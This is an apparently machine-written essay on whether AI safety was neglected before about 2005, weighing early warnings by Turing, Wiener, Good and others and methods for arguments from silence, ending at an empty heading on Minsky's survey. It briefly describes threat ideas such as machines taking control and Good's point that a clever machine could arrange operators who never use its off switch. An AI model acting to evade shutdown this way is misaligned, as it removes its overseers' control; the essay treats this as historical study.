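# Was AI safety absent from artificial intelligence research before about 2005?

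## The claim and what would count against it

AI safety is work on making artificial intelligence systems avoid serious harm and do what people want. It has only recently become a field with its own institutes, conferences and funders. People who write about its history often say that from about 1950, when artificial intelligence research began, to about 2005, researchers tried to build thinking machines without asking how to make them safe or benevolent. Others reply that some of the most famous people in computing did ask. Both sides can cite true facts because the claim has two versions, and most of the evidence bears on only one of them.

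The strong claim is that no researcher before about 2005 saw that an intelligent machine might do great harm by its own actions, or that its designers would have to do something about it. The weak claim is that people had these ideas but no one worked on them.

One dated passage by one researcher is enough to disprove the strong claim. The weak claim would still be true even if every prominent researcher of 1965 had written a page of warning and then returned to other work. To disprove it, a historian would have to find people who spent working time on the problem, funding for that work, and papers that built on earlier ones.

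### The field in outline

The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" for a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. According to Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024), he wanted to bring together researchers from several disciplines who were working out how a machine might think. For roughly the next three decades, most of them worked on symbolic AI, which uses rules written by people to manipulate symbols such as logical formulas or positions on a chessboard. Expectations were high. Herbert Simon, who attended the workshop, predicted that within twenty years machines would do anything a man can do. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) dates that remark to 1956, though the usual citation is to a book Simon published in 1965.

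The machines were not built by the predicted dates, and in the 1970s funders cut their support, the first of the field's "AI winters". Funding returned in the 1980s with expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge (of blood infections, say) as a large set of if-then rules, and with Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year state plan for intelligent computers. By the end of the decade confidence had collapsed again. Shi and colleagues note that hand-written rules are hard to extend to new or changing situations. Research moved towards machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence reading group*, dates this shift to around the 1990s. The deep neural networks behind present-day systems became widely used only after 2012, so they do not bear on the question here.

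Because of this history, silence about safety has to be read differently in different decades. A researcher in 1965 who expected human-level machines by 1985 had good reason to think about what they would do, so if he wrote nothing about it, that needs explaining. By the 1990s the field had a reputation for empty promises, and many of its members avoided mentioning human-level machines in print, which kept them from discussing the dangers too. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), by a researcher with ten years in the field, explains his colleagues' later reluctance in a similar way. He had assumed they had good reasons for not worrying about human extinction, but came to think the main reasons were cultural and historical, including the failed cycles of hype.

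### Who makes the claim, and who denies it

In about February 2020, a user of LessWrong, an internet forum that has hosted much of the modern discussion of AI risk, posted the question *Did AI pioneers not worry much about AI risks*. The user found it noteworthy how little the pioneers of the 1940s to the 1980s seemed to care, and wondered why nobody in the 1950s had written a book like *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 study of machines far cleverer than people. The post offered three possible answers. The pioneers may have cared and published a good deal, and the user did not know the history. They may have privately known that powerful AI was a long way off, whatever they said in public. Or the risks may be so counter-intuitive that it took another sixty years of thinking to understand them.

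Of these, only the suggestion that the pioneers did care disputes the claim. The other two accept it and try to explain it.

The idea that researchers privately doubted progress is hard to test, because the public record, including Simon's forecast, points the other way. Such doubt also cannot by itself explain why others were quiet, since Alan Turing spoke up despite thinking the machines were far off. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* quotes Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, as calling such machines "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and he still expected them to take control if they came.

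Commenters on LessWrong made a stronger case that the risks are counter-intuitive. One invoked Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people do without effort is often the hardest thing to mechanise. A clever person imagining an intelligent machine in 1955 would have pictured giving it orders, as he would a human assistant. People understand what someone means by an order without effort, so he would not have seen this as a problem, let alone as the difficult part. Another commenter suggested that before computers were widely networked, pulling the plug looked like a sufficient answer. These are reasonable guesses about how people thought, but neither commenter produced a passage from the period in which a researcher reasons that way. At least one writer of the time, the statistician I. J. Good, considered pulling the plug and rejected it as an answer in 1970.

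In a third reply, a commenter questioned what "little attention" means, which is a bigger problem for the weak claim. The commenter guessed that about the same percentage of writing on machine intelligence dealt with risks in the early decades as in 2020, and that the total had grown roughly a thousandfold. If that were right, 3,000 papers on risk in the later period would correspond to only three in the earlier one, which would be easy to overlook. The commenter gave no figures for the percentage, so this is only a hypothesis. But it does show that comparing raw counts of early and recent papers could not establish whether risks were neglected.

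Specialists have made the claim too. In a December 2024 survey of work on the safety of language models, Shi and colleagues write that early research concentrated on algorithms and specific tasks, "largely neglecting long-term ethical and safety concerns". They say this in passing and don't support it with a count of papers or a study of the period. They are making only the weak claim, since in the same paragraph they credit Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), with pointing out the risks early. Their introduction traces the worry to a book he published in 1950.

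The best-known denial of the claim came from a 2016 dispute about what experts thought at the time. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts considered superintelligent AI a threat. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They listed Turing, Wiener, Good and Marvin Minsky among those who had pointed to the long-term risks, and added that, to their knowledge, none of the four had called superintelligent AI imminent.

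That list refutes the strong claim, but it is weaker evidence if the claim is narrowed to "nobody in AI research". Turing died two years before the Dartmouth workshop, Wiener's cybernetics was partly a rival of the new field, and Good was a statistician. Only Minsky made his career in AI. The list is no evidence against the weak claim, which Dafoe and Russell come close to conceding. They credit Wiener with clearly stating, in 1960, the danger of deploying a system more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, and then remark that "we still have not solved it". The problem could have stayed unsolved for 56 years because it is hard or because hardly anyone tried to solve it, and their article, which was about expert opinion in 2016, contains no evidence on which explanation is right.

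A 1972 conference on the social implications of machine intelligence is a case where one of the two claims holds and the other does not. Powell (2023) found that the researchers there predicted risks but put off any action until the technology was more capable. Whether they were right to wait is disputed. In a later forum discussion of a long, detailed list of AI dangers, one commenter doubted that making such a list in 1980 would have been meaningful, because anyone drawing up a plan would have had only toy examples to work from, like ELIZA, a simple conversation program of the 1960s. On that view the weak claim is true and nobody was at fault. Powell, by contrast, calls the participants' plea that 1972 was "too early" disingenuous.

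The commenter is right that a researcher in 1980 could not have studied many of the specific failures on a modern list, because nobody had yet built the systems that fail in those ways. But researchers could have discussed general questions without a working machine. In 1970, Good wrote that he hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, and he wanted an association for that purpose.

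### Sorting the evidence

Another participant in the same discussion observed that those who foresaw the danger early had mostly written as if speculating about the course of the cosmos, and that devising a plan takes further audacity. A gloomy aside is very different from a funded project, and calling both "concern" hides what is in dispute. This section therefore distinguishes four grades of attention, illustrated with invented sentences.

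1. A remark names a danger. "A machine cleverer than its makers might one day stop taking their orders."
2. A requirement lays down that machines must be built to serve people, without giving a way to do it. "Whoever builds such a machine must see to it that it has our welfare at heart."
3. A proposal gives a method. "Let the machine infer its operator's wishes from his past decisions, and stop and ask him whenever two inferences conflict."
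4. A programme has people, money and repeated publication. "In the third year of the grant our group of five tested the inference method on a warehouse robot, and we report here why it failed."

A remark or a requirement is enough to refute the strong claim. A proposal is some evidence against the weak claim, since it shows that someone worked on the problem, but it doesn't refute the claim if nobody takes it up. Only a programme does. The grades measure commitment, regardless of quality.

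Lists of early warnings tend to mix the grades. The fullest is a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* by Luke Muehlhauser (2012), who then ran an institute devoted to AI risk. It has thirteen dated entries from 1863 to 1993, including a play, several novels and lectures by the mathematician John von Neumann. One entry is a true requirement, Good's 1959 statement that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". The timeline is good evidence that the ideas were circulating, and Muehlhauser argues from it that they grew gradually as they passed from person to person. It doesn't show how much work anyone did, because he set out to record when each idea first appeared, not how often people returned to it. He also called it incomplete, and it omits Wiener.

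The evidence needs sorting by subject as well, because three different worries go under the heading of dangerous machines.

Harm from people's use of machines includes unemployment, automated warfare and surveillance. The machine does what its owner wants, and the harm comes from the owner's aims or from the effects on everyone else. Loss of control is the worry that a machine acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and that they cannot stop it. Benevolent design is the task of building a machine whose own goals serve people, rather than guarding against it from outside.

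Writers switch between these without noticing. In 2024, Fortune listed privacy, copyright, disinformation, bias, lost jobs and the destruction of humanity, and wrote that many of the same dreads have followed AI since its inception. Many have, but someone who feared for factory jobs in 1964 had not necessarily thought about runaway machines. Writers treat Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) similarly. One person replying to *Did AI pioneers not worry much about AI risks* said AI risk was among the book's major themes, but admitted not having read it. Shi and colleagues, citing the same book, describe the concerns of that time as largely social and ethical.

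The worries sometimes overlap, so that a text belongs under both headings. A passage from Stanisław Lem's novel *The Investigation* (1959), which another LessWrong user quoted, begins with harmful use, in an arms race where each side builds ever larger strategic computers. Any parliament that hesitates over a machine's demands for money risks letting the enemy pull ahead, so parliaments stop deciding, and by the end nobody is in control.

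People can fear losing control of machines without considering how to make them benevolent. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler warned that machines would come to hold supremacy over the world, and he proposed destroying them all. Good rejected the off switch in 1970, arguing that a clever enough machine could arrange to have operators who would never use it. He concluded that people had better keep an eye on the machine's "motivation". Good's concern with design therefore bears on the claim that early researchers never considered how to make machines benevolent, while Butler's fear of losing control does not.

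### Why 2005 is only a rough boundary

No event in 2005 marks the start of AI safety. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) covers a narrower subject, the prevention of AI risks on the scale of human extinction, and divides its history into three periods. It describes the first, which ends at the turn of the millennium, as mostly speculation. The second includes arguments that borrow tools from decision theory and probability, along with the first research centres. The third begins shortly after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The online *Timeline of AI safety* also has a period of scientific speculation that ends in 2000. The reason to choose 2005 is that Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford that year, which gave the subject a home in a university.

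The choice of year affects the verdict. No dedicated institute existed by the end of 1999, but a period ending in 2005 includes the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. With the later date, a defender of the weak claim must argue that a small body outside the universities was not part of AI research. That is arguable, but the defender can no longer claim that no one was working on the problem.

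The record is also incomplete for the years closer to 2005. From 1991, some of the liveliest discussion took place on the extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for future technology argued about intelligent machines. Muehlhauser reports that messages from the list's early years remain private by agreement among the subscribers. Many of the ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later published were first discussed there, so people began working on them earlier than the publication dates suggest.

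## How to show that a subject is missing from a literature

Nobody has read everything that AI researchers wrote between 1950 and 2005. Anyone who defends the weak claim, that people had the idea of dangerous machines but did no work on it, therefore has to use an argument from silence. They infer that the work did not exist because the documents they have read do not mention it.

Historians distrust arguments from silence. Pliny the Younger watched the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 and described it in two letters to the historian Tacitus, but neither mentions the destruction of Pompeii. In daily life, though, people argue from silence all the time and are usually right. For example, a man who has heard nothing about his sister getting married can be fairly sure she is still single.

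If the event had happened, the sister's silence would be more surprising than Pliny's. She would have told her brother, whereas Pliny was writing about his uncle's death and his own escape and had no need to list the ruined towns. Silence is good evidence of absence when a writer would probably have mentioned the subject had it been current, and a searcher would probably have found the mention.

### The rule in odds form

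Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact:

odds of presence after silence = prior odds of presence × P(silence | present) / P(silence | absent)

P(silence | present) is the probability that a search of the documents finds no mention of the subject even though it was current in the field. If the subject was absent, silence is almost certain, so the bottom of the fraction is close to 1 and can be ignored. The updated odds then depend only on the prior odds and P(silence | present). If the documents would probably not have mentioned even a current subject, P(silence | present) is also close to 1, and finding nothing hardly changes the odds.

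If a mention is at all more likely when a subject is present, failing to find one lowers the odds that the subject is present. The popular saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore strictly false, though people keep repeating it because the drop in the odds is often tiny.

*Religion and Arguments from Silence* (Milstead, 2018) estimates how strongly a single author's silence counts against an event, using a method that the philosopher Timothy McGrew published in 2014. McGrew asks how likely the author was to notice the event, how likely he was to record it if he noticed, and how likely the record was to survive and reach historians if he made one. Multiplying the three probabilities gives roughly the chance that we would have a mention if the event had happened. If each is 0.9, the product is 0.73, and silence lowers a 50% belief in the event to 21%. If each is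 0.67, the product is 0.30, and the belief stays above 40%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that if AI researchers were discussing the dangers of intelligent machines in 1992, one of them had a 0.8 chance of noticing, and that anything he wrote had a 0.9 chance of reaching us. Technical journals had little room for speculation, and talk of human-level machines could damage his reputation, so suppose he had only a 0.1 chance of writing about the discussion if he noticed it. The chance that we would have a record from him is then about 0.07. If we were 50% confident that the dangers were being discussed, finding no record from him would lower that only to 48%.

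Researchers can also easily misjudge which records survive. Muehlhauser told readers of his timeline that the extropians mailing list was private before 1998. A commenter who had copied the public archive found messages in it from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser replied that he had probably got the year wrong.

An argument from silence is even weaker when it depends on a second writer's account of the first. Milstead's main example is Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity. Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the gospels of Luke and John, because the church historian Eusebius, who had read Papias, does not report that he mentioned them. For a mention to reach us, both men had to notice the fact, record it and leave a text that survived, so there are six probabilities to multiply. If each is 0.6, the silence changes a 50% belief by about one percentage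 point. A modern writer makes the same kind of argument by concluding that nobody worked on safe machines in the 1970s because surveys from the 1980s cite no such work.

Nobody can measure these probabilities for a dead author. Milstead recommends trying the highest and lowest values that a reasonable person could defend, to see whether the conclusion holds for both.

### Thirty silent documents

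Many documents that don't mention a subject can show that it was missing from a literature, even when one such document can't. Suppose a historian reads 30 documents and none mentions the subject. The numbers in this example are invented. If the subject was current and each document independently had a 10% chance of mentioning it, the chance that none would is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If each had only a 2% chance, it is 0.98^30, or about 55%. The table gives the historian's belief that the subject was current after finding no mentions, for two initial levels of belief.

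| Chance that each document would mention a current subject | Chance that all 30 are silent | Belief afterwards, starting from 50% | Belief afterwards, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 4% | 14% |
| 5% | 21% | 18% | 46% |
| 2% | 55% | 35% | 69% |

Two people can read the same 30 documents, find no mention of a subject, and still assign probabilities of 4% and 69% to the same claim about it. Much of the disagreement about early AI may arise this way, because some people assume that a researcher who worried about safety would have said so in print and others don't.

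The calculation also assumes that the documents are independent, and in early AI they were not. A handful of American laboratories did much of the work of the 1960s. If the 30 papers came from five laboratories, and everyone in a laboratory followed the same custom about speculative remarks, the historian would effectively have five observations. If each had a 10% chance of mentioning the subject, there would be a 59% chance that none of them did.

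Some kinds of document are also more likely than others to mention a danger. A survey of the field's open problems has a place for one, but a paper on a faster way to search chess positions does not, whatever its author thought. Suppose that a subject researchers were discussing at the time had a 1% chance of appearing in a technical paper and a 40% chance of appearing in a survey. Twenty technical papers would then all omit it 82% of the time, while five surveys would all omit it only 8% of the time. A few proposals, textbooks and funders' reports can therefore be better evidence of whether a subject was missing than many ordinary papers.

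### What an empty search rules out

A historian who finds no mention of a subject in a random sample of documents can calculate how common the subject could still have been. If a share p of all documents mention the subject, the chance that a random sample of n documents includes none of them is (1 − p) to the power of n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives the largest share consistent with finding none, at the usual 95% confidence. For small shares, this is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

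If none of 30 documents covers a subject, its share of the literature could still be up to about 10%. If none of 300 does, the share could still be up to 1%. In a literature of 20,000 papers, 1% is 200 papers, which is more than enough for a research programme.

The 3/n bound assumes that the reader of n papers never misses a mention. If the reader spots only a fraction d of the mentions, the bound rises to 3/(n × d). A careful reader who would catch 80% of the mentions in 300 papers can rule out shares above 1.25%. A keyword search of 3,000 papers that would catch only 5% of the relevant ones gives a bound of 2%, which is a weaker bound than the one from carefully reading 300.

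Putting an upper limit on how common a subject was also requires a random sample, in which every document had the same chance of selection. Famous books are not a random sample. People remember some of them for their warnings, so a collection of classics will exaggerate how common warnings were. A celebrated author is also freer to speculate than a doctoral student writing up a program. Famous books are still worth reading, because a textbook that every student used is better evidence of what the field taught than a hundred unread reports. But a historian who finds no warnings in 30 famous books cannot conclude that at most 10% of the literature contained them, because those books don't represent the whole literature.

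A researcher needs a complete list from which to draw a random sample, such as the contents pages of a conference's proceedings. The result holds only for that list. A sample of American and British proceedings would give no upper limit on how much Soviet researchers wrote about AI safety.

### Searching for words that came later

A database can search 300,000 papers in a second, so few historians will read 300 themselves. But a search returns only papers that contain the search terms, and the terms for AI safety have changed.

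The term "AI safety" is itself recent. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) write that Yampolskiy coined "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", and its short form "AI Safety", in 2010. They claim only the first use in a peer-reviewed publication, and accept that someone may have used the phrase informally before then. According to them, the most common earlier names were "machine ethics" and "Friendly AI". In a footnote, they also cite a 1995 engineering journal article with a similar phrase in its title, "Safe AI—is this possible?"

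A search for "AI safety" that returns nothing before 2010 shows only when the phrase caught on. Even the older names for the subject are of little use for searching the first decades of the literature. In 1970, for example, Good used the words "ultraintelligent machine" and "safeguards".

The two main attempts to count the field's papers both had this problem. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019. Its general search terms were "AI safety" and "safe AI", and its ethics terms were "machine ethics", "friendly AI" and combinations such as "existential risk" with "AI". For technical topics it used terms like "reward hacking", which means that a program earns its reward without doing the task its designers intended. It found steady growth in AI ethics from 2003, hardly any work on policy before 2018, and a marked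 rise in overall activity from 2015.

Those results support the weak claim less than they first appear to. The start date leaves out the first 35 years, and Juric and colleagues adjusted their search terms until about 90% of the papers returned were relevant. That limits the number of irrelevant papers in the count but doesn't show how many relevant papers the terms missed, which is what matters here. They also dropped the term "verifiability", roughly whether one can prove that a system will behave as specified, because no search for it gave clean results. An engineer of the 1980s who wanted a program to behave safely might well have used that word. Juric and colleagues warn that their terms may have made the counts too low or too high.

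Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used a broader search in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords in two databases for the combination of a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage in a system's life, such as design or operation. They had 2,666 papers when they closed the search on 1 November 2023, and found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, the oldest from 2000. After screening, they kept 383. Their chart of papers per year starts in 2015, and they report growth from 2016.

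The broad words suit older work better, but the screening suits it poorly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded any paper whose stated motivation lacked a clear need for safe AI, and any paper tied to one particular application. These rules are sensible for a review of present-day methods, but they would exclude a hypothetical 1987 paper on an expert system that monitors a chemical plant, even if it were entirely about preventing explosions. Their chart also begins in 2015, so it cannot show the state of research in 1987, and they do not suggest that it can.

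A review of research on self-driving vehicles shows that a false gap can look convincing. For *A Systematic Literature Review about the impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Nascimento, Vismari and colleagues (2019) searched databases with no date limit for entries containing the word "safety", one of three terms for AI, and one of seven terms for a self-driving vehicle. The search returned 4,870 entries, but only 230 had the right words in the title, abstract or keywords. After removing duplicates and reading the abstracts, they kept 59 papers, the oldest from 1987. They found nothing from 1991 to 2002, a period they call the topic's "first winter", and 51 of the 59 papers appeared from 2012 onwards.

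Nascimento and colleagues found no work on the safety of self-driving vehicles for a period of 12 years, but they are careful to say that this was under the criteria they had adopted. In the middle of that period the United States government was funding a consortium to develop automated highways, and in August 1997 the consortium showed cars driving themselves on a motorway near San Diego. Some of those engineers very probably wrote about safety. But they used the terms "automated highways" and "intelligent vehicles", which were not among the search terms, and a control engineer had no particular reason to call his work artificial intelligence. The 12-year winter therefore does not show that everyone stopped thinking about the safety of self-driving vehicles.

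Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's list of notable AI failures has an even odder gap, with entries for 1959, 1982 and 1983 and then none until 2010. AI programs surely failed during those 27 years, and the compilers themselves remark that it is harder to find systems that don't fail. But they drew largely on web pages and press reports, and journalists wrote far more about AI failures after 2010 than before.

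### Was the share of work on risk any smaller?

The LessWrong commenter guessed that risk took up about the same share of writing in the early decades as in 2020. None of the three counts can refute this, because none is given as a share of all the papers on AI or vehicles published in the same year. Juric and colleagues list the growing number of journals and conferences as a possible source of bias.

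The guess that early papers dealt with risk as often as later ones can be tested by putting a figure on the later share. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker estimated in 2016 that about 100 people were fully engaged in making AI safe, out of some 10,000 scientists working towards intelligent machines, or 1%. This is a round number from advocates, and it counts people rather than papers, but it is adequate for a rough calculation. If 1% of early papers also dealt with risk, a random sample of 300 should contain about three of them, and would contain none only 5% of the time. Finding none in such a sample would therefore count heavily against the guess.

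If the true later share was nearer 0.1%, the same sample would contain no papers on the subject 74% of the time, even if the guess were correct. The historian would need to read 3,000 papers for a fair test, which for the 1950s and 1960s might mean nearly every paper in the field.

If the guess passed, it would show that early researchers were, on average, at least as interested in risk as later ones, which would be a good answer to anyone who accuses them of carelessness. It would not refute the weak claim, because 1% of 10,000 people is 100, who can hold conferences and correct each other's mistakes, while 1% of 200 is two, who may never meet.

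### Finding what was never there

A historian determined to avoid false gaps can make the opposite mistake and find the subject everywhere. The historian Quentin Skinner made the classic criticism of this mistake in his 1969 essay *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*. He complained that his colleagues searched old books for early versions of later doctrines. They credited an author with a theory he had no means of formulating, on the basis of a few scattered remarks. For example, scholars had found the separation of powers in the work of Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century political writer, although others worked out that doctrine centuries later. Skinner's test was whether the author could ever have come to accept the historian's description as a correct account of what he meant.

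Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas about AI risk fails this test in places. He files Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947) under "perverse instantiation", a term from Bostrom's then-forthcoming *Superintelligence*. In the story, machines are ordered to serve people and guard them from harm, so they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise those who resist. Williamson would surely have agreed that a kind rule, followed too strictly, can ruin the people it protects, but it is much less clear that he had any view on how to specify a machine's goals.

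Another entry quotes von Neumann, who in 1949 described a level of complexity above which machines could build machines more complex than themselves, in a process that might become "explosive". Muehlhauser writes that von Neumann came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. That may be so, but the quoted passage is about what one automaton needs in order to construct another, and it contains no warning. Good's 1959 requirement that machines serve human beings can be read as a safety concern without reinterpretation. A list that gives each of the three texts one entry makes them look like equally strong evidence of early concern about safety.

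Skinner also objected to historians who blame an author for leaving out a doctrine he never set out to discuss, and this objection applies to the argument from silence too. It makes no sense to fault a researcher in 1965 for ignoring the misbehaviour of trained neural networks. But if he expected his machine to work, it is fair to ask why he wrote nothing about what it might do once it did.

A commenter on *AI Risk & Opportunity* complained that its timeline was a "cherry picked set" because it left out the many clever people who doubted the idea. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea before 1993, when his timeline ends. The commenter answered that people don't bother to criticise an idea in print until it becomes popular.

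The complaint is fair as a description of the sample. When another commenter proposed the film *The Terminator*, Muehlhauser turned it down because he could think of no new idea in it, and nobody counted the works that failed to qualify. But this doesn't defeat the timeline's purpose. Muehlhauser wanted to show how many people had contributed and to discourage hero worship, and a list of only the works that qualified can do that.

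If sceptics see no need to write, as the commenter's second point suggests, then a researcher who considered the danger and dismissed it will publish nothing about it, just like one who never thought of it or one who worried and kept quiet. Published documents alone can seldom distinguish these three cases. Private papers sometimes can, as when material in an archive corrected the published account of a 1972 meeting on machine intelligence.

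### Estimating what two lists missed

Comparing two lists of hits can help measure what is missing from them. Ecologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what fraction of a second catch is marked. If a third of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a third of the fish in the lake.

The same goes for texts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 early texts on dangerous machines exist, and that one compiler finds 20 of them, a third. A second compiler, working separately, finds 15. On average, a third of his 15, or five, will also be on the first list. Someone who has only the two lists can estimate the total by multiplying their lengths and dividing by the overlap, which gives 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. Together the lists contain 30 different texts, so both compilers missed the other 30.

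If the second compiler had read the first list and copied five of his other ten entries from it, the overlap would be ten, and the same calculation would give 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The lists would name 25 texts between them, so the search would look almost complete, with only five texts missing, when 35 actually are. Fame has the same effect without any copying, because two compilers working independently will both think of well-known authors such as Turing.

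Two real lists can illustrate the method. Muehlhauser's timeline, counting main entries only, covers seven authors of twentieth-century non-fiction. The list that Dafoe and Russell published in 2016 has four names, and two of them, Turing and Good, are among the seven. The estimated total is 7 × 4 / 2 = 14 authors. The two lists together contain nine, which suggests that about five are missing from both. The numbers are so small that this is only an exercise, since one more shared name would have lowered the estimate to about nine and one fewer would have raised it to 28. But both lists favour famous people, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, and some less familiar authors are probably missing from both.

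### A protocol

A proper test of the weak claim would begin by choosing two sets of documents before anyone reads them. The first is every proposal, survey, textbook, funder's report and presidential address that set out what the field ought to do, because an omission there is the strongest evidence. The second is a random sample of ordinary papers. From 1969, when the first large international AI conference met, the historian can draw this sample from conference proceedings. For earlier years, the historian would have to assemble a list from the report series of the few laboratories. Each decade needs its own sample because an omission means different things in different decades. If sixty papers from each of five decades contained no mention of safety, they would show only that the share of papers mentioning it was below about 5% in any one decade. Lowering that limit to 1% for every decade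 would take 1,500 papers in total.

A workable rule is to count a passage as a mention only if it describes, in the vocabulary of its time, serious harm that an AI program might do through its own behaviour or a way to make such a program serve people. Under this rule, "The program must never recommend a fatal dose" counts, but "The program must not crash when the user mistypes a command" does not. Remarks about unemployment or surveillance go into a separate column, so that nobody can later add them to the total or object that they were left out.

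For each passage that qualifies, the readers answer four questions:

1. Does the harm come from the machine acting against its operators' wishes, or from the machine doing what they asked?
2. Is the passage a remark, a requirement, a proposal or part of a programme?
3. Does it cite earlier writing on the same problem?
4. Did anyone later cite it for that reason?

Two people should read every document separately, ideally one who expects to find safety work and one who does not. A high rate of agreement should not reassure them, because if each marks three papers out of 300, with none in common, they still agree about 294 papers, or 98%. The overlap between their finds is more informative, and they can use it to repeat the fish calculation and estimate how many passages they both missed. If one finds 12 passages, the other finds ten, and eight are the same, there are probably about 15 in all.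 They have found 14 between them, so they have probably missed about one.

Keyword searches can supplement reading if someone tests them first. The historian collects 20 early texts already known to be relevant and checks how many the search returns. If it returns only two, it probably also misses nine out of ten of the relevant texts that are still unknown, so an empty result is very weak evidence that the subject was absent. The known texts must come from different kinds of source, or the test will overestimate how much the search finds.

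Whenever the readers find a relevant passage, they follow its citations backwards and forwards, outside the sample if necessary. Texts found this way don't count towards the percentages, but without them the readers can't tell whether one paper led to another. The readers should also agree beforehand on what would change their minds. A dozen passages by writers who had never read each other would not refute the weak claim, but four papers from one funded group, each building on the last, would, even if no other document in the sample mentioned the subject.

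## The founding research programmes, 1955 to 1969

If early AI researchers had regarded safety as a research problem, it should appear in the documents that set the field's research agenda. Five documents from the field's first fifteen years come closest to doing that. John McCarthy or Marvin Minsky wrote four of them, alone or with others, and the fifth reprints a survey by Minsky. The five are good evidence of what two very influential founders wanted the field to do, but they are far from independent of one another.

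The relevant points in each document are the machine's intended goal, who would choose that goal, and whether the text mentions harm or control.

### Seven topics for one summer

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for support for ten people to work together for two months. The other two proposers were Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories. They started from the conjecture that one can describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. Their typescript ran to 17 pages, most of them about the four men's qualifications and interests. The proposal proper took up five pages and listed seven topics:

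1. Automatic computers. The proposers thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, more than the speed or memory of the machines.
2. How to program a computer to use a language.
3. How a network of hypothetical neurons could form concepts.
4. How to measure the size of a calculation, so as to tell efficient methods from inefficient ones.
5. Self-improvement.
6. How a machine could form abstractions from sensory and other data.
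7. Whether creative thinking is competent thinking with some guided randomness added.

None of the seven topics is about harm, control or the choice of a machine's goals. The proposal comes closest to discussing goals under the fourth topic, where it defines a well-defined problem as one with a mechanical test for whether a proposed answer is valid. A person poses the problem and supplies the test, and the machine looks for an answer that passes.

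The Dartmouth proposal's fifth topic, self-improvement, takes up three sentences. McCarthy and colleagues wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably do things best described as self-improvement, that some schemes for this existed, and that people could probably study the question abstractly as well. They did not ask whether a machine that had rewritten itself would still work on the problems its owner set. Their statement of the research problem therefore falls below a remark, the lowest of the four grades of attention. Good's requirement that machines serve human beings came four years later.

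McCarthy's new name for the field also separated it from Wiener, the man most likely to raise the subject of safety. According to Wikipedia's article *Dartmouth workshop*, McCarthy wanted to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. That doesn't show he was avoiding Wiener's warnings in particular, but researchers who defined their work as something other than cybernetics were less likely to take up its founder's worries.

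### The advice taker

McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, described the advice taker, a program he had not yet written. A person would give it facts in a formal language, and it would deduce what to do and then do it. McCarthy first presented it at a symposium in Teddington, England, which a progress report by McCarthy and Minsky dates to November 1958.

In McCarthy's example, a man sitting at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. Sixteen premises cover where things are, where one can walk or drive, and what follows from going somewhere. One of them states the goal, want(at(I, airport)), and the last turns goals into action:

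x, canachult(x, prog(y, z), w), want(w) → do(y)

In words, if situation x holds, if doing y and then z can ultimately bring about w, and if someone has entered w as wanted, then do y. Here y is walking to the car and z is driving it to the airport.

The rule places no condition on a plan's other effects, so a route across a neighbour's flower beds would satisfy it as well as a route by road. McCarthy's notation also treats what the person wants and what the machine pursues as the same thing, although making them match is the whole difficulty of benevolent design. "I" is the man at the desk, but the program acts as soon as it deduces do(go(desk, car, walking)).

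Three other features of the paper could be mistaken for safety work by a reader with later ideas in mind. McCarthy listed five things a system would need to evolve human-level intelligence, one of which was that "the improving mechanism should be improvable". He gave the advice taker a short list of "standing orders" that would change rarely or never. He also wanted people to be able to correct its behaviour just by telling it things, without knowing how it worked inside.

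McCarthy wanted all three for reasons of ability and convenience. The improvable mechanism would make the system more capable. The standing orders were meant to fetch relevant facts from memory, and set no limits on what the program might do. Being able to take instruction mattered because, he argued, a program can learn only what someone could have told it. He wrote nothing about harm and would hardly have accepted "a method for keeping machines under control" as a description of what he was doing, so the paper fails Skinner's test as safety work.

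The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel opened the printed discussion by saying the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", which Good had recently proposed. He protested against the assumption, as he somewhat caricatured it, that a carelessly specified program would manage difficult tasks. Careless specification later became a central worry in AI safety, but Bar-Hillel's complaint was that the program would fail to do the job, not that it would do something dangerous.

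### Minsky's survey

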